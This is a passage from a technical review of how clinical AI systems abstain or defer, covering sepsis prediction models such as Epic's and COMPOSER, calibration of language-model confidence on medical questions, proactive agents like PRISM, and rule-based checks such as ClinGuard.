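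When the researchers split the images at random, so that training and test images had the same mix of resolutions, the AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.994 and the system made no mistakes on the most certain quarter of images. Resolution may not explain the whole difference, because the first test also left far fewer images for training. Recalibrating with temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036, but the system would still defer the same images because temperature scaling doesn't change their order by entropy.

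Entropy was highest for ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel whose milder grades even experts find hard to judge, and lower for polyps and severe inflammation of the esophagus. Using five networks instead of one raised accuracy on the kept quarter only from 84.3% to 85.2%.

In a throat cancer dataset, the same method was correct for every patient in the quarter with the most certain predictions. That quarter contained only about 18 people, so the true error rate could be as high as 15%.

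### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis alerts, unlike these image and text classifiers, have moved from stored records to use in working hospitals. The best-known early example is the first sepsis model from Epic, the electronic records company behind the deterioration index. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of that model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model sent an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, a figure that Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) cite in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

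Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician ordered tests or treatment, so its model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores produced after clinicians had acted.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments. The model alerted staff at some point for about 41% of patients with sepsis. Sensitivity was 14.7% when only alerts within a six-hour window were counted, and the median warning time was zero.

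Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. At 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The cut-off needed for this sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

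The new version also abstains in one situation. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%. The practical loss is probably smaller, because the definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so staff had probably recognized many of these patients already.

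As with the early warning scores, the results depend on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers three hospitals near Boston, reports that the second version had a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients, which may have made it less accurate.

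### How COMPOSER recognizes unfamiliar cases

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), has abstention built in. It calculates a sepsis risk every hour, but first checks whether the patient's data resemble what it saw in training. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe the check, which works as follows:

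1. A small network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to older measurements.
2. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from septic patients and one from patients without sepsis, and measures how unusual it would be in each set.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If there are 30 such examples out of 1,000, the share is 3%.
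4. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk.

An indeterminate label can therefore result from missing tests, recording errors or a kind of patient that was rare in training, and it does not indicate a risk close to 50%. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, COMPOSER rejects novel cases, whereas an entropy gate rejects ambiguous ones.

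The developers tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients at UCSD and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The share of hours labeled indeterminate was:

| | Hours without sepsis | Septic hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER rejects septic hours about half as often, partly by design. Its developers chose the stored examples based on how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, favoring choices that kept sensitivity high. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic hour rejected, so most patients with an indeterminate hour also received a score in time to help.

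### Fewer false alarms, but the same predictive value

The researchers compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network that used the same input data, testing on intensive care patients at Emory who were not in COMPOSER's training data. COMPOSER reduced false alarms from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient-hour, or from about 142 to 21 a day in a full 20-bed unit. But the reported positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%.

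The two results cannot both be right if they count the same alarms. If false alarms fell by 85% and the predictive value barely changed, true alarms must have fallen by about 84%. The figures imply 0.088 true alarms per patient-hour for the ordinary network and 0.014 for COMPOSER. But only 3.0% of the hours were septic, so even an alarm in every septic hour would produce only 0.030 true alarms per patient-hour, which would limit the ordinary network's predictive value to about 9%.

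The sensitivities and specificities give a more believable comparison. The target sensitivity for the models was 80%, and COMPOSER's actual sensitivity was 78.9%.

| Emory intensive care | Ordinary network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| Reported positive predictive value | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Predictive value implied by sensitivity and specificity | about 7% | about 21% |

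By this calculation, the predictive value roughly tripled. However, false alarms may have fallen by less than reported. The specificities imply a 72% fall, from about 0.32 false alarms per patient-hour for the ordinary network to 0.09 for COMPOSER. The study's alert policy silenced a model for six hours after each alarm, which would limit it to about 0.17 alarms an hour. The ordinary network's count of 0.296 exceeds that limit, so the silencing can't have been applied to it, though it may have been applied to COMPOSER's count.

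For Emory's emergency departments, by contrast, the COMPOSER paper reports a predictive value of 13.4%, which is lower than the 27% implied by the model's sensitivity and specificity. These mismatches make the published predictive values a poor basis for estimating how many alerts would be useful on a ward.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from abstention. COMPOSER avoided false alarms in an additional 24% of the hours without sepsis, and it labeled about a quarter of all hours without sepsis indeterminate. Abstention could explain the whole improvement only if the ordinary network would have raised an alarm in nearly every indeterminate hour. COMPOSER also treats old measurements differently, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

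The gain was smaller in the emergency departments, where UCSD later introduced the alert. There, COMPOSER produced 0.047 false alarms per patient-hour and the first Epic model 0.050, but Epic's reported predictive value was higher (35.9% compared with 20.8%). COMPOSER's advantage there was that it warned earlier, at a median of 1.0 hour before clinicians suspected an infection, compared with 0.1 hours for Epic's model.

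Some of COMPOSER's false alarms may still have been useful. About half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ damage or a need for mechanical ventilation.

### Deaths before and after the alert

UCSD turned the alert on in two emergency departments on December 7, 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had passed the cut-off, the alert appeared with the main factors behind the score. The nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way or that a doctor would be notified immediately. Nurses chose the last option for about 55% of alerts and closed only 5.9% without replying. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average.

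*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert was introduced with 1,152 from the first 145 days after. It used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alert, adjusting for the season, earlier trends, the number of visits, and patients' age, sex, COVID-19 status and severity of illness.

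| | Before the alert | Expected without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that the alert reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths in five months. More than half of this reduction depends on a statistical model's prediction that mortality would have risen without the alert. The observed fall, from 10.3% to 9.5%, amounts to about nine deaths and could be due to chance. Adjusting for the season is reasonable, because the alert ran mainly in winter, when sepsis tends to have worse outcomes. But the earlier data covered only two winters, both during the pandemic, so the seasonal effect is hard to estimate.

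A change in who counted as septic could also have lowered the death rate. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert prompted doctors to test and treat more patients with mild illness, some of those patients would have entered the study and lowered the death rate. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter infections could also explain the rise, and recorded severity was similar in both periods, so these figures do not show that the alert failed. Deaths among all emergency patients would be less sensitive to the definition.

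The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The study had no comparison hospital without the alert over the same months, although UCSD had no other improvement project under way.

Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse replied to the alert that a doctor would be told immediately. This could explain how the alert saved lives, but nurses probably chose that reply for patients who looked more ill, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway. Antibiotics also came about 13 hours earlier when the nurse replied that they suspected no infection than when the nurse gave no reply, though this result was borderline. The reply itself is unlikely to have caused that difference.

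The study compared COMPOSER, which gave no alert in indeterminate cases, with having no alert system. It did not test a version that always gave a score, so it cannot show what abstention contributed. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

COMPOSER-LLM adds a second check for ambiguous cases. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert immediately. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, where most alerts from the original model were false, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. A separate calculator then ranks the conditions by probability. In these cases, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

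The language model therefore only finds evidence, and the calculator weighs it. When Shashikumar and colleagues (2025) instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity on past cases was 34.4% and positive predictive value 35.1%, compared with 72.1% and 52.9% for the full system. They used Mixtral 8x7B, which is now old, so a newer model might do better at the direct question. Because only the middle range of scores needed a search, the system called the language model about ten times a day.

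The team ran the system on live data in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024, in silent mode, so staff never saw the alerts. The numbers of alerts below follow from the reported percentages:

| 754 encounters, 139 with sepsis | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |
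| True alerts | about 98 | about 98 |
| False alerts | about 290 | about 70 |

A three-quarters reduction in false alerts is too large to be chance, and the results on past cases were similar. With only 139 septic patients, however, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to 78%. The two systems may also have found different patients, despite their equal sensitivity. COMPOSER alone used a cut-off of 0.6, so COMPOSER-LLM could detect additional patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and miss others between 0.6 and 0.75. A hospital would want to know which patients COMPOSER-LLM missed that COMPOSER alone had detected, and how ill they were.

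The scoring rules also favor the new system. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without it and the notes suggested an infection, nurses would have received an alert that the study did not count as false. The predictive value on a ward would therefore be lower than 58.2%, but the published figures do not show by how much.

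The study included only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once. If COMPOSER never scored some septic patients that high, its sensitivity among all septic emergency patients must be lower than 70.8%. The system also needed at least one clinical note before it could make a prediction, which could delay alerts in a busy department.

Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of those patients probably needed a doctor's attention, even though they did not meet the definition of sepsis. To estimate the benefit fairly, doctors would need to review the alerts that the language model suppressed in the same way, since some of those patients may have had infections too.

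### What staff should do with an indeterminate patient

COMPOSER-LLM re-examines ambiguous scores but still gives no score to a patient with unfamiliar data. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and whether the underlying risk score is high or low, then responding to each group differently, for example by ordering more tests.

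COMPOSER labels septic hours in intensive care indeterminate half as often as other hours, so at Emory an indeterminate label would lower the chance that an hour is septic from 3.0% to about 1.5%. That is just below the 1.6% at which the example ward's agent would request an infallible recheck. About a quarter of all hours would be indeterminate, so a nurse who responded to every one in a 20-bed unit would make about 120 extra checks a day.

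A single hour without a usable score seldom justifies a visit, but the screen should show that the score is missing so that staff do not assume the risk is low. If the cause is missing data, the most useful message identifies the missing measurement, since taking it may restore the score and reveal the problem. An agent with a belief state should also carry its earlier estimate forward, because the lack of a score is not evidence that the patient has improved.

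A nurse's visit becomes worthwhile when the label persists for several hours, when the patient's risk was already rising, or when the underlying score is high. When the score is high, COMPOSER's abstention prevents alarms caused by faulty data but could also hide a very ill patient with unusual results, so a recheck is the better default. The UCSD studies did not test any of these rules. A hospital could start by running them on its own records without alerting staff, counting how many visits each rule would require and how many septic patients it would reach before anyone had ordered antibiotics.

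## Language-model agents that answer, ask or escalate

COMPOSER-LLM used its language model only to search patients' notes for evidence. Many newer agents use the language model for more, such as naming the diagnosis, deciding whether to interrupt someone or drafting the order. Such an agent still needs a probability to compare with its action threshold, but a language model doesn't return one the way a classifier does.

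### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that the answer can sound confident even when those probabilities indicate high uncertainty. Designers can estimate the model's confidence from the token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers, or they can ask the model to state it.

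Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is one letter in a multiple-choice question, because the probability of that letter works like a classifier's output. Longer answers are harder to score. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of 35%, so many methods average the token probabilities instead. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", also split its probability.

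Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of answers, so differences in wording alone do not increase it. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect invented answers. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose the ward agent asks ten times why a patient's blood pressure has fallen, and six answers attribute it to sepsis, three to bleeding and one to a clot in the lung. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over the wordings would be 3.32 bits.

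Semantic entropy is zero when a model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, and it can be high when a question has several right answers and the model has made no mistake. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes how to convert entropy into a confidence score that equals 1 when entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as entropy rises. A hospital would still have to compare this score with outcomes before using it as a probability.

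Stated confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model gives when prompted. A related method is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes stated confidence as the most practical option, because it needs no access to the model's internals, but as poorly calibrated without further training. Measuring agreement between answers takes several runs, and token probabilities become less reliable after training on human feedback, which chat models usually receive.

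### Calibration on medical questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probability with stated confidence on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. Every model tended to be overconfident. Calibration error was below 10% for GPT-4o, above 30% for GPT-3.5 and above 40% for the small model Phi-3-Mini.

Token probability gave every model a lower (better) Brier score than stated confidence did, though GPT-4o's scores differed only slightly (0.09 and 0.10). The worst scores were 0.35 for token probability and 0.42 for stated confidence. For the weakest models, both measures did worse than assigning 50% to every answer, which uses no information and would score 0.25.

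Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, where the correlation between the two was at most 0.124. Stated confidence was high for 88.4% of the answers in the study's "Score 1" error category, from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. That percentage is less informative than the correlation, because a model with high stated confidence in nearly every answer will also have it in nearly every wrong one.

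Studies outside medicine disagree about which confidence measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another that favored token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favored agreement between answers. It also shows that the ranking can change with how the measures are compared, even for identical answers. There are also many methods to choose from, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) covers 27 for medical consultations alone.

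A hospital therefore has to test the combination of model, prompt and confidence measure that its agent will use, and retest it when the supplier changes the model. The medical results above come mostly from models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be better calibrated. Exam questions also have one right answer and include the facts needed to find it, whereas a patient's chart often lacks some of the facts needed.

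### Accurate models that do not abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond when a medical question is missing an important fact. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, found the fact in each question whose absence would most hinder a correct answer and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then gave the models both versions of each question, with and without an extra option to abstain.

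They tested about two dozen models: open ones from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families with up to 32 billion parameters, and four from OpenAI. These are some of the AMBOSS results when the option to abstain was available and the prompt included no worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy, complete question | Accuracy, fact missing | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
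| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55.3% | 43.7% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 42.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3% | 24.7% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.3% | 13.6% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, got about 40% of the incomplete questions wrong and never abstained. The smallest Qwen model abstained often, but just as often when it had all the facts, so its abstentions did not indicate missing information.

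Reviewers also checked a sample of answers from the Qwen models and judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The models abstained on five of those 38, or 13%, and on two others where abstention was unnecessary. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 4% to 28%.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain helps more than larger models or more elaborate prompts. Part of this effect comes from the test's design, because a model cannot choose an option it isn't given. They also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which an extra option can enlarge just by being included. Adding the option to abstain increased Phi-4's average set from 3.3 options to 4.2, close to the one option that its inclusion alone could add. For GPT-4.1, removing a fact enlarged the sets more (from 2.4 to 3.3) than adding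 the option did (to 2.7).

The evidence against elaborate prompts is also weak. The "step-by-step" prompt asked for reasoning but also told the model it only needed to output the option, and the researchers scored a single token. For Qwen3 14B, the reported accuracy, set size and abstention rate in "thinking mode" each equal the average of the model's results with and without worked examples, so the thinking-mode comparison may not measure reasoning.

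Worked examples helped at least one model, Qwen3 8B. With them, it abstained on 29.1% of incomplete questions, up from 10.6%, and on 6.0% of complete questions, down from 7.6%. In about a quarter of the pool of examples for incomplete questions, the right answer was to abstain. A designer who wants a model to abstain should therefore offer the option and show when to use it.

All four OpenAI models had an abstention rate of exactly zero in every AMBOSS setting, a result that also needs checking. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy was 56.71% on both complete and incomplete questions, which looks like a recording error. Machcha and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities supplied by OpenAI may contain artifacts. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models, whose token probabilities aren't available, and the newest OpenAI model they tested dates from April 2025. The strongest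 models of late 2026 still need to be tested in the same way to see whether they abstain more reliably.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that lacks a fact can also ask for it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theoretical framework for agents that can stay silent, ask, assist (with a suggestion or draft that the user can reject) or act. The framework extends Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities to a sequence of decisions. Leaving aside effects such as politeness, a question is worth asking when its value of information exceeds the utility lost by asking. That value is zero if no possible answer would change what the agent does, as with a nurse's recheck at a belief of 34%.

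The framework also shows why a fixed cut-off on the probability that a user needs help can be wrong. Two users may be equally likely to need help, but the agent may have a good suggestion for one and a poor or risky one for the other. Staying silent also has value, because the agent can keep watching and step in later.

Tang and colleagues treat permission as a fixed limit, not as a cost that benefits can outweigh. The agent keeps a record of what people have authorized, and a user's habit of accepting suggestions doesn't count as authorization. An agent that isn't allowed to order a drug may ask for permission but may not place the order without it, however large the expected benefit. A second limit caps the probability of severe harm. If the cap is 1%, the agent can't choose an action with a 2% chance of severe harm, even if that action is best on average.

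Learning from feedback is difficult because an agent sees how people respond to its offers but often can't tell whether they needed help when it was silent. If it is trained to maximize acceptance, it learns to offer help when people readily say yes and may neglect others who would have benefited. This is less of a problem on a ward, where records show who deteriorated whether or not the agent paged. The framework is a survey and a theory, so it provides no evidence that agents built this way help people more.

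### PRISM: need, acceptance and slow reasoning

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an agent that separately estimates the probability that a user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It offers help when

probability of acceptance ≥ C_FT / (C_FT + probability of need × C_MD)

This is the two-action threshold, except that a missed detection counts for less when it is doubtful that help is needed. If a miss is twice as bad as a false trigger, the cut-off is 33% when help is certainly needed, 50% when the chance that it is needed is 50%, and 83% when that chance is 10%.

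PRISM's formula multiplies the probability of need by the probability of acceptance as if the two were independent, which can keep the agent silent when it should offer help. Suppose 30% of users need help, all of them would accept it, and nobody else would. Both probabilities are then 30%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false trigger, silence has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and an offer has an expected loss of 0.7, so the agent should offer. The formula counts the 30% twice and puts the expected loss from silence at 0.3 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.36, so the agent stays silent.

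Acceptance is also an unreliable basis for deciding when to page nurses on a ward. If they have stopped trusting the alerts, the estimated probability that they will accept one falls, and the agent will page them less often even though patients need help just as much.

When the probability of acceptance is within ten percentage points of the cut-off, PRISM runs a second, slower round of reasoning. Fu and colleagues tested this on ProactiveBench, which contains recorded events from coding, writing and daily life, with 233 clips in the test set:

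| Reasoning | Share of offers that were right | Tokens per case | Time (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 71.1% | 510 | 176 ms |
| Always slow | 75.2% | 693 | 312 ms |
| Slow only near the cut-off | 78.8% | 541 | 196 ms |

About 11% of cases needed the slow round, which explains the small increase in time. It is less clear why selective reasoning should be more accurate than always reasoning slowly. The gain in accuracy is less well established than the saving in computing, because the test set is small and another table in the paper gives 73.1% for what appears to be the same setting.

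### Did poor calibration defeat the cost-based threshold?

Fu and colleagues also compared three cut-offs on the underlying model before training or calibrating it. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision for positive predictive value:

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 92.4% | 72.0% |
| Calculated from the costs | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| Calculated from the costs and the estimated need | 72.4% | 68.3% |

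They attribute the failure of the cost-based cut-offs to uncalibrated probabilities. That is plausible in principle, but poor calibration alone can't explain the drop from 92.4% to 38.5%. Lowering the cut-off on the same scores never reduces the number of cases caught, so the cost-based cut-off must have been above 50%. The correct formula gives a cut-off above 50% only if a false trigger costs more than a miss.

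An error in the formula is another possible cause. The paper's appendix turns the cost ratio upside down in one equation, and a footnote gives the inverted version as the one behind the reported results. With a miss twice as bad as a false trigger, the two versions give:

| Probability of need | Correct cut-off | Inverted cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 83% | 17% |

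The inverted formula sets the cut-off highest when help is most needed. But in a separate test, recall fell from 100% to 90% as the penalty for false triggers rose, which is what the correct formula predicts. It is therefore unclear which version produced the ablation, so it does not prove that a fixed 50% cut-off is safer. Plotting the cut-off against each penalty before launch would reveal an inverted formula within minutes.

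In a cleaner test of calibration, using the trained model, temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 21.5% to 12.2% for need and from 13.2% to 7.4% for acceptance, but raised precision only from 74.8% to 77.1%. Estimating need affected precision much more, as precision was 46.2% with acceptance alone.

Most of these results depend on language models as judges. A majority vote of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided whether each user needed help and would accept it. DeepSeek-R1 also generated PRISM's training data, so the judging may favor PRISM. Seven volunteers labeled 229 events and agreed with the majority vote on 89.1% of them. PRISM still outperformed DeepSeek-R1 when people did the scoring, with 74.0% of its offers right compared with 70.0%. But the volunteers were judging records of other people's activity, and nobody in the study was interrupted while working.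 The benchmark also contains no health care tasks.

### Entropy as an error signal in longer tasks

Agents that search the web or a patient's records take many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, tested whether entropy reveals the bad steps. For each step, they averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole response. When the average was high, a second model gave the agent a hint based on past mistakes.

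With the Qwen3 8B model, entropy distinguished wrong from right intermediate steps with an AUC of 0.62, and wrong from right final answers with an AUC of 0.72. A wrong intermediate step therefore had higher entropy than a right one only 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. If entropy were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an entropy threshold that stopped 80% of wrong intermediate steps would also stop about two-thirds of the right ones. A threshold that stopped 80% of wrong final answers would also stop about half of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a competent agent often has high entropy mid-task because it is exploring several paths.

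The cut-offs did not carry over between models. With the 8B model, hints for intermediate steps became possible at an entropy of 0.31 and certain above 0.41. With the 32B model from the same family, the corresponding values were 0.88 and 1.38. A step with an entropy of 0.6 would therefore always trigger a hint with the 8B model but never with the 32B model.

Step entropy, though a weak signal, was still useful for deciding when to give hints, since an unnecessary hint does little harm. With hints, the 8B model's average accuracy on four web benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5%, though the gain reflects the quality of the hints as well as their timing. On a ward, step entropy could prompt the agent to reread the chart, but it is too weak to decide whom to page, because an unnecessary page takes a nurse away from another patient.

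### Fixed rules before or after the model

Two health care designs from 2026 limit the language model with fixed rules but put the rules in different places. In *ClinGuard*, the model proposes an action, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility, and a separate program checks permissions, evidence, hospital policy, completeness and who is responsible. The program then approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person. It gives measurable criteria, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, priority over the model's reading of a phrase like "hemodynamic instability". If the program has to rely on an interpretation of free text and confidence is low, it requires revision or escalation.

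*SuperSenseDoctor* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors older people at home with WiFi signals, radar and a heat sensor. Fixed rules first compare each second's readings with set limits and the person's usual values, and call the language model only when they detect an event such as a fall, an unusual breathing rate or a conflict between sensors. The model then recommends observation, a message to the resident, a call to the family or an emergency alert that a person must confirm. The most dangerous combinations bypass the model.

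| | ClinGuard | SuperSenseDoctor |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Language model proposes an action | Fixed rules detect an event |
| Second step | Fixed rules check the proposal | Language model interprets the event |
| Response to low confidence | Revision or escalation to a person | A sensor-quality event that can call the model |
| Tested on | 1,500 proposals with planted faults | 60 hand-written states, 24 triage scenarios and 45 minutes of sensor data |
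| Not tested on | Live care or naturally occurring errors | Long-term use at home |

ClinGuard's developers planted five kinds of fault, including invented policy numbers and out-of-date patient information. The checks caught 91.1% of faults in synthetic records and 87.4% in real, stored hospital records. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check fired on the faulty proposal and not on the original, so a check that fired on every proposal would get no credit. Most of the misses in the synthetic records involved absent paperwork. The originals lacked the same paperwork, so the check had already fired on them and these faults could not count as caught.

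No proposal was approved in these tests, partly because the records lacked required forms. So the tests show that the program can recognize planted faults, but not how often it would let a sound referral through. The developers have not yet calibrated the 0.9 confidence cut-off on hospital data. They plan a randomized trial at Duke Health that starts with the system running silently.

SuperSenseDoctor's rules gave the expected result for 58 of the 60 states, and its language model, GPT-5.4, gave the expected response in 22 of the 24 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the model's true success rate could be as low as 73%. The sensor recordings are far too short to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if 45 minutes passed without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as four an hour, or nearly 100 a day.

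The order of the steps determines which mistakes the second step can correct. In SuperSenseDoctor, the model can dismiss a false event but isn't given problems that the rules missed. In ClinGuard, the rules can block a bad proposal but can't act on a referral that the model didn't propose. A ward agent using either design would therefore need a highly sensitive first step, which could be a calibrated classifier with a low threshold.

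ClinGuard also authorizes nothing if it can't verify the current policy or write to its log. This default is sensible for drug orders, where acting wrongly is more dangerous than not acting. If a ward used the same default for pages, a software fault would block the agent's pages for every deteriorating patient, so pages need a backup route that doesn't depend on the checker.

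## How people respond to the gate, and how to monitor it

A gate that defers leaves its hardest cases to people. The studies of CoDoC and of hybrid mammogram reading estimated how well deferral would work by combining the AI's decisions with decisions doctors had already made without it. This method assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides exactly as they would have without the AI.

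### Clinicians and the deferral message

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely each condition was and chose whether to treat it (with antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, respectively).

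Every clinician first handled three patients without AI, then six with an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the deferral message in place of some scores. Clinicians in the deferral group could not continue until they confirmed that the message did not mean the condition was present or absent.

The researchers built the deferral rule by hand from the known diagnoses. Out of 135 predictions, three for each patient, it withheld 28, of which only about 10% were correct. No real gate could do this, because it would need the diagnosis in advance. But the rule made it possible to measure how clinicians react to deferral separately from how well a gate chooses its cases. For the conditions with those 28 predictions, the results were:

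| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(An earlier version of the paper put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Seeing the wrong predictions made treatment decisions significantly less accurate than having no AI, and significantly increased both unnecessary and missed treatments. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but missed treatments were still significantly higher, by 35%. With the predictions withheld, missed diagnoses were also 18% higher than without AI (46% versus 39%) and treatment accuracy was lower (55% versus 62%), but both differences could be due to chance.

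Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions that still had a score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. Clinicians in the deferral group also rated the cases as slightly more difficult.

The rise in missed treatments is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and deferral restored it almost completely. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, and no group continued without it, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any change from the first column. Only the comparison between the two AI groups was randomized, and their rates of missed treatment were almost identical. The safest conclusion is that hiding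 wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments they caused but did not reduce missed treatments.

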